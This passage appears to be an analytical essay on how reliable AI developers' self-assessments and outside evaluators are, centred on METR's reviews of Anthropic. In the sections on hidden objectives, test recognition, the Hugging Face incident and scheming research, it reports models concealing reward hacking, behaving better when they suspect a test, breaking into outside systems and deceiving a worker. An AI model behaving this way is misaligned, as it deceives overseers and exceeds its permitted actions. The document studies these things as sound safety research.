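The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

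Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them by direct message. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the error.

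Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so an employee who misread the question and ticked the lowest box would not have received a message. Klein and Roodman's stopping bias arises in a similar way, when physicists look for errors only after an unexpected result. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure in them, so it rated the selective follow-up a minor problem. It had a similar worry about the survey's wording, because the title named the safety level at issue and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

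METR also found a gap in the argument. Showing that full automation is far off does not rule out much faster progress. Progress could speed up that much if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, leaving people to choose only the direction of research.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It still agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That is a good reason to believe the risk was very low, but Anthropic did not have months of public use as evidence when it released the model.

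METR began the review on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. Its findings did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR recommended that future surveys have more participants, neutral wording, and a lowest answer such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

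### What programmers believe about their own speed

METR had another reason to distrust the survey. In 2025 it had run a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 per cent.

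The programmers had no obvious stake in the answer, so self-interest is not needed to explain this mistake. One likely cause is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who finished in two hours with AI could only guess how long he would have taken without it. Screen recordings also showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and more time giving instructions, waiting and checking the output. Waiting may feel easier than typing even when it takes longer.

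The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who already knew their projects very well. METR (2026) reported that newer models probably sped programmers up, but that its method had become unreliable. In the follow-up trial, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less.

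These figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial left out the largest time savings. Medical trials have a similar problem when patients who know they are in the control group drop out.

Readers therefore can't use the trial to correct programmers' impressions by a fixed amount, but it does show that those impressions can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. This matters because Anthropic's staff later reported enormous gains. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, questioned an early figure, that AI had made them four times as productive. Taken literally, that would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four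 hours in each hour without getting tired. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

By October, employees were saying in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

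Counting output does not rely on memory, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding tools alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling. Even if he was right, progress in AI also depends on computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster.

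### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a risk threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that the company makes two years of progress in one.

Anthropic's next Risk Report appeared in August. It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests no longer distinguished between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR later recalculated the figure from the company's internal data and got 1.97, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

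The public wording was literally true, since the estimated speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not distinguish it from a speed-up of 1.1. The survey's lowest box had the same problem. An estimate of 1.97 is also weak evidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold, because any reasonable margin of error would extend past 2.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. METR plotted the index for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that it began rising faster around October 2025, at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about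 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this broader estimate as 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic's own documents had given lower figures. Its September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the one on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR said its estimate was higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer, unreleased models, a correction that an outsider with only public data could not have made.

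The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he estimated the speed-up at about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found more convincing, so readers could examine the test-score argument Ord criticized but not METR's main one.

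The estimates that people discussed in 2026 measured different things, which partly explains why they are so far apart.

| What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Staff's impression of their own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| METR's overall estimate of the pace of improvement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |
| METR's estimate from test scores | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
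| Ord's reading of the test scores | About 1.4 times |

METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the speed-up look larger than it was. Anthropic's acceleration also looked smaller in comparison with other companies' models than with its own earlier models, perhaps because Anthropic had been catching up with those companies.

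Outside sceptics had erred in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood with no product to protect, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. He had good reasons to doubt the employees' claims, but his own estimate was still inaccurate.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

METR's range included 2, so its estimate alone could not show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already passed the threshold.

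The answer also depends on whether one compares the present pace with the past pace or with what the pace would be now without AI. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, then on a simple reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report denied that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That denial could be true even if METR's central estimate is right.

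Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR on the day it published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

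Five days later, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In an earlier version of the filing, it had warned only that it might do so imminently. In a technical report dated the day before the new filing, Anthropic had stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the report and the new filing can both be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

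Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low estimate, because crossing the threshold calls for costly security and monitoring, but also a reason to prefer a high one, because investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. The change between August and November could also be an honest response to new models and to METR's work. The documents do not show which of these mattered, but a convenient answer is easier to reach when the threshold does not specify whether it applies to a model or a company, or to past or expected progress.

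### Searching for a hidden objective

Blinding can help with a different kind of self-evaluation, in which a developer checks whether a model has aims it is not supposed to have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have such an aim and asked four teams to find it. The teams did not know what the aim was or how the researchers had trained the model.

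During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model to exploit these errors and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted.

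Three of the four teams discovered the objective within the three days allowed. They had the training data and the model's internal parameters, and they searched the data, studied the model's internal workings and tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The difference in access may explain the result, but a single team with limited access is not enough to measure how much access matters.

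The organisers knew the right answer and the teams did not, so the game could measure whether the auditors' methods worked. Pfungst's trials with Clever Hans had a similar advantage. Developers who examine a new model don't know the right answer, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or their methods are poor. Games like this one give some idea of how strongly finding nothing suggests that a model is sound.

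The game did not test whether auditors can resist an incentive to find nothing. These teams were trying to solve a puzzle, while a team that examines a model shortly before launch may cost its employer money by finding a problem. All four teams also received the same altered model, so the game could not show how often they would have reported a hidden objective in an ordinary one.

### Models that recognise a test

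An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, as a patient in a drug trial can guess which pill he has been given. It may then behave better during the test than it does with real users.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for random guessing. Later models may be better at this.

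A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the model believed it was being tested.

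This is Wiener's problem again, so the error can arise even if nobody at the developer wants a flattering result. But it usually favours the developer, which then has less reason to look for it.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also study records of ordinary use, much as Gujarat's engineers made unannounced visits, but ordinary use contains few of the situations that worry safety researchers most. A developer cannot wait for its model to get a real opportunity to sabotage a power station, so it has to invent one, which may look too convenient to be real.

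### A plan that its author can rewrite

Capability thresholds are the closest thing developers have to pre-registration. A developer names a level of ability in advance and says what it will do when a model reaches that level. This makes it harder for the developer to revise its view of which abilities are dangerous after seeing that a model is profitable.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic defined the second and third levels and promised to define the fourth "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define the fourth level.

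Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which were missing. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy on the same web page did. This was a partial disclosure by CONSORT's standard for changes to a medical trial.

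The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's original commitment to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The new version introduced safety roadmaps with goals on which Anthropic would publicly grade itself. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he no longer thought promises by one company made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would not be safer if one developer paused while the rest continued.

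That may be correct, and Anthropic made this change openly. But the company already had strong competitors in 2023, so a commitment that would not hold under competition was weak from the start. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month, but does not claim that the money caused the change. By then a pause would have cost the company far more than in 2023, when its valuation was about $4 billion.

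This is a more severe problem than researchers face with pre-registration, because a developer that follows its plan may have to delay its main product while rivals sell theirs, whereas a psychologist may have to report a disappointing result. The developer can avoid the delay by rewriting the plan before the threshold matters. Publishing each version at least lets outsiders compare the developer's promises, as they could compare Protzko and colleagues' paper with its registration.

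A plan also has to specify which tests, which models and which earlier period will be used to measure a doubling in the pace of progress. Without those details, the measure is as vague as "blood pressure" in a drug trial. The plan must be equally specific about what happens once the threshold is reached. Anthropic had planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then. Rodriguez notes that when Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

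### Twenty-seven private versions

A developer can also use an outside test and report only the best results. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that developers often cite in their advertising. Brand loyalty should have little effect on the votes, because visitors learn which models they are judging only after they vote.

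*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, showed how a company could still influence the ranking. The Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and decide which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart, so chance alone could move a model up or down the ranking.

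Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. If the company publishes that score and withdraws the others, readers will overestimate the version even though the votes were blind and honestly counted. The unpublished drug trials that Oostrom studied had a similar effect.

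The Arena's operators replied that any developer could ask for private testing, and that they calculated public scores from votes cast after a model's release. Fresh votes would remove the luck from the winning version's score, but the company would still benefit from knowing which of its versions Arena visitors liked best, and visitors may like cheerful or long answers that are no more correct. Meta went further with Llama 4, ranking near the top with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

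Several of the critics worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard. As Popper would have expected, their competing interest gave them a reason to look for problems, and readers could judge the evidence without trusting their motives. The critics recommended that the Arena limit private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores. This would let readers know how many attempts lie behind a published success, much as a registry does for drug trials.

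### When Claude grades Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a measure that does not depend on employees' impressions of their own speed. The index rates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26 per cent of the work was at that level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

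Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues provides some evidence for this risk. It found that language models tended to prefer their own summaries to those of other models and people, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it.

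A grader with a constant bias could still measure change correctly, because the bias would affect February and August alike. But if a company switches to a newer grading model in between, and that model applies "most of a task" more generously, the index can rise without any change in the work. AI already played at least a collaborative part in more than 90 per cent of the research, so a slightly more generous reading could move many tasks from collaboration to leadership. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but it could inflate the figure by an amount readers cannot estimate.

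Blinding helps little, because a grader can't rate how much the AI did without knowing what it did. Repeating the measurement would work better. People who did not know Claude's ratings could rate a random sample of the same tasks, as engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. Another company's model could also rate them, though models trained on similar text may share some errors.

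People outside Anthropic also use Claude as a checker. Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics in his estimate of how much Anthropic's researchers had gained from AI, but that no second person had. This is less worrying than the index, because any reader can repeat a calculation, whereas rating who led a piece of research takes judgement and the records behind the rating are private.

Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures regularly, but the industry has no standard method. If each company used its own model as the grader, a difference between two companies' figures could come from their research or from their graders. Having each model grade a sample of the other company's work would help distinguish these causes, but both companies would have to give a competitor's model access to their research records.

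## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI developers?

An outsider who could read a developer's internal records would not have to rely on the developer's ratings of itself. Until 2026 developers rarely allowed this. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluators worked remotely, sending a model questions and reading its replies. They learned something about the model but little about how the developer used AI internally or whether its safeguards worked there.

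In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first work by an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of this kind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised evaluators similar access. Better access does not make evaluators independent, because the developer may still choose them, pay them and decide what they can publish.

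### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that review them, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models pursue the aims they should. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

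Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has reasons to stay on good terms with a client that may one day buy it, although the refusal suggests that it values its independence.

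Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an evaluator's team and choose which employees the team talks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so the magazine has an interest in criticising the company. But it disclosed the lawsuit and took much of its evidence from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, so readers can check the criticism without trusting the magazine's motives.

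A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets. But if it can reject evaluators without explanation, it can also keep out critics, and if it picks the interviewees, it can keep evaluators away from worried employees.

METR has criticised a developer that chose it. In the spring it called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in October Anthropic still gave METR closer access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and a company may benefit more from a critic's approval than from a supporter's.

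In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent evaluation, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", even though scarcity usually favours the seller. Developers probably have this power because they can usually go without an outside evaluation if they dislike an evaluator's terms.

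### Fees, free access and shares

METR takes no fee for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. A developer that withdrew its cooperation could leave METR with much less to evaluate, though it would not reduce METR's income.

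Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict. In September Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. An unfavourable safety report could therefore cost another part of Accenture money. American accounting firms were in a similar position when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

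Evaluators have argued in an open letter that people should not work as embedded evaluators for developers they have other significant business with. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. The need for that trust gives Accenture a reason to be honest, but Arthur Andersen had the same reason when it audited Enron.

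Evaluators may also own shares in the company they assess. Developers pay staff partly in shares, and many AI experts have worked for a developer and kept theirs. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take shares back from former employees. An evaluator who held Anthropic shares in the autumn of 2026, just before the company planned to sell shares to the public, would have had a direct financial interest in his findings.

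Some evaluators also have personal ties to developers. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who understand the systems. William Foote Whyte faced the same choice between distance and knowledge when he moved in among the young men he studied.

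### What do evaluators get to see?

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days, but it got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

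An evaluator with too little time or access is more likely to miss problems, which usually favours the developer. When four teams searched a model for a hidden objective, only the team with the least access failed to find it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers could not query the model involved.

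The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More access would not have solved this problem without more time or people.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes much further. CNA reported in October that Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic's staff can tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models. According to Infobae, the six work apart from the rest of METR to keep the company's secrets from spreading.

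OpenAI has offered less. Apollo will have six people working at the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, though OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

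Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR. Even so, when the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Those staff had legal powers and public salaries, which METR's six employees lack.

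### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR study its most capable internal models and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission, but could not have made themselves very hard to stop.

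The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements, but they could still influence it. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its unpublished information. Companies could also remove or anonymise this information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

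Letting developers withdraw silently creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials. Suppose five developers take part in an assessment and the one with the weakest safeguards withdraws. Readers see four fairly good results and never learn that a fifth developer took part. Nothing suggests this happened in METR's pilot, but readers could not have found out if it had. The option to withdraw also gives a company that stays influence over the evaluator, who knows it might leave.

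METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also said that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk.

An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend. But if METR applied that rule less strictly to flattering claims than to critical ones, the report could be too favorable to the companies even though every sentence in it was true. Anthropic's survey had a similar fault, since the company followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

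METR stood by its conclusions. Its main finding, about the four companies together, was unflattering, so the report probably left out more information about individual companies than about the overall risk. METR also wrote that future assessments should have clearer rules on what information evaluators and the public receive. A reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

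### Most of the key evidence removed

Redactions did more damage to the assessment that METR published in November, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. In a statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

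Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. Outside readers might have interpreted it differently, but they never saw it and had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. METR did publish one direct criticism. According to KSL, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

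Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who defended the redactions, said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. He added that the risks METR was worried about would increase if the details helped other developers go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he called the decision a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

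His argument is plausible, because competitors would want to copy any method that greatly speeds up research. But it could justify removing almost any strong evidence about why research is accelerating, and Anthropic also profits from keeping such methods secret. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Someone other than the evaluator could check evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a redacted version. A second evaluator could also read what Anthropic removed and state whether it supported METR's conclusions.

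### The dispute over editorial control

While METR was working on that assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over the terms of embedded work. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

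The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but make it harder for one evaluator to compare developers.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it kept a right to approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It removed confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

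Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's answer is consistent with such a contract. But when the developer decides what is confidential, and the best evidence of risk is confidential, the right to remove that evidence can have much the same effect as a right to approve the report.

Anthropic now divides its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

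These terms are better than those for METR's November report, which came from a separate project. They are also better than those for its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. How much better will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and assessing how fast its research is moving requires that kind of evidence.

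The tiers also give new evaluators a reason to please Anthropic, because the company decides who has earned its trust. An evaluator whose first reports are mild may gain the right to publish freely sooner than one whose first reports are harsh.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it makes interviews less useful for learning things nobody wrote down.

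Evaluators may also soften a report when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it, though they said the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern is public-spirited, but it will apply to every report as long as developers are free to refuse outside evaluation.

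### Do evaluators share a bias towards alarm?

These pressures mostly favour developers, but evaluators may have a bias in the opposite direction. Many of them entered the field because they feared AI could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators who share this fear are less likely to notice its effect on their work, and adding more of them would help little if they tend to make the same errors.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, raised this concern about research on scheming. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers do not want. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, ran a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed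 that Nim was forming sentences. Terrace later found from video recordings that Nim was largely repeating signs his teachers had just made. The teachers had been prompting Nim without realising it, as von Osten had done with his horse.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of scheming. Researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked a proper control condition, and described models as if they had human motives when simpler explanations were available. Much of the work also came from a small, close-knit group who expected dangerous AI soon. In a famous anecdote from 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. METR's predecessor had run the test, and many people who repeated the story left out how much the researchers had helped the model.

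Researchers who study scheming can reply that they are mostly trying to find out what models can do. In its best-known study, from 2024, Apollo claimed that leading models were capable of scheming, and a few clear cases are enough to support that claim. Readers often take those cases to show that scheming is common, which they don't. The case for concern has become stronger since 2025, because agents at more than one developer have acted outside their instructions on real systems. But an agent can break rules to finish its task without having a secret aim.

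Some people who worry about AI also publish reassuring findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. METR's trial found that coding tools slowed programmers down. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Such researchers therefore do not report only bad news, though they could still lean towards alarm on average.

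A bias towards alarm does not necessarily offset the bias that comes from depending on developers. An evaluator might be too gentle about one company's conduct and too pessimistic about AI in general. On some questions, both biases favour the same answer. A finding that AI is rapidly speeding up research may bring donations to a safety nonprofit as well as investors to a developer. McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions is therefore weaker evidence for them than it would be if they had clearly hurt his company.

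### Standards and a common fund

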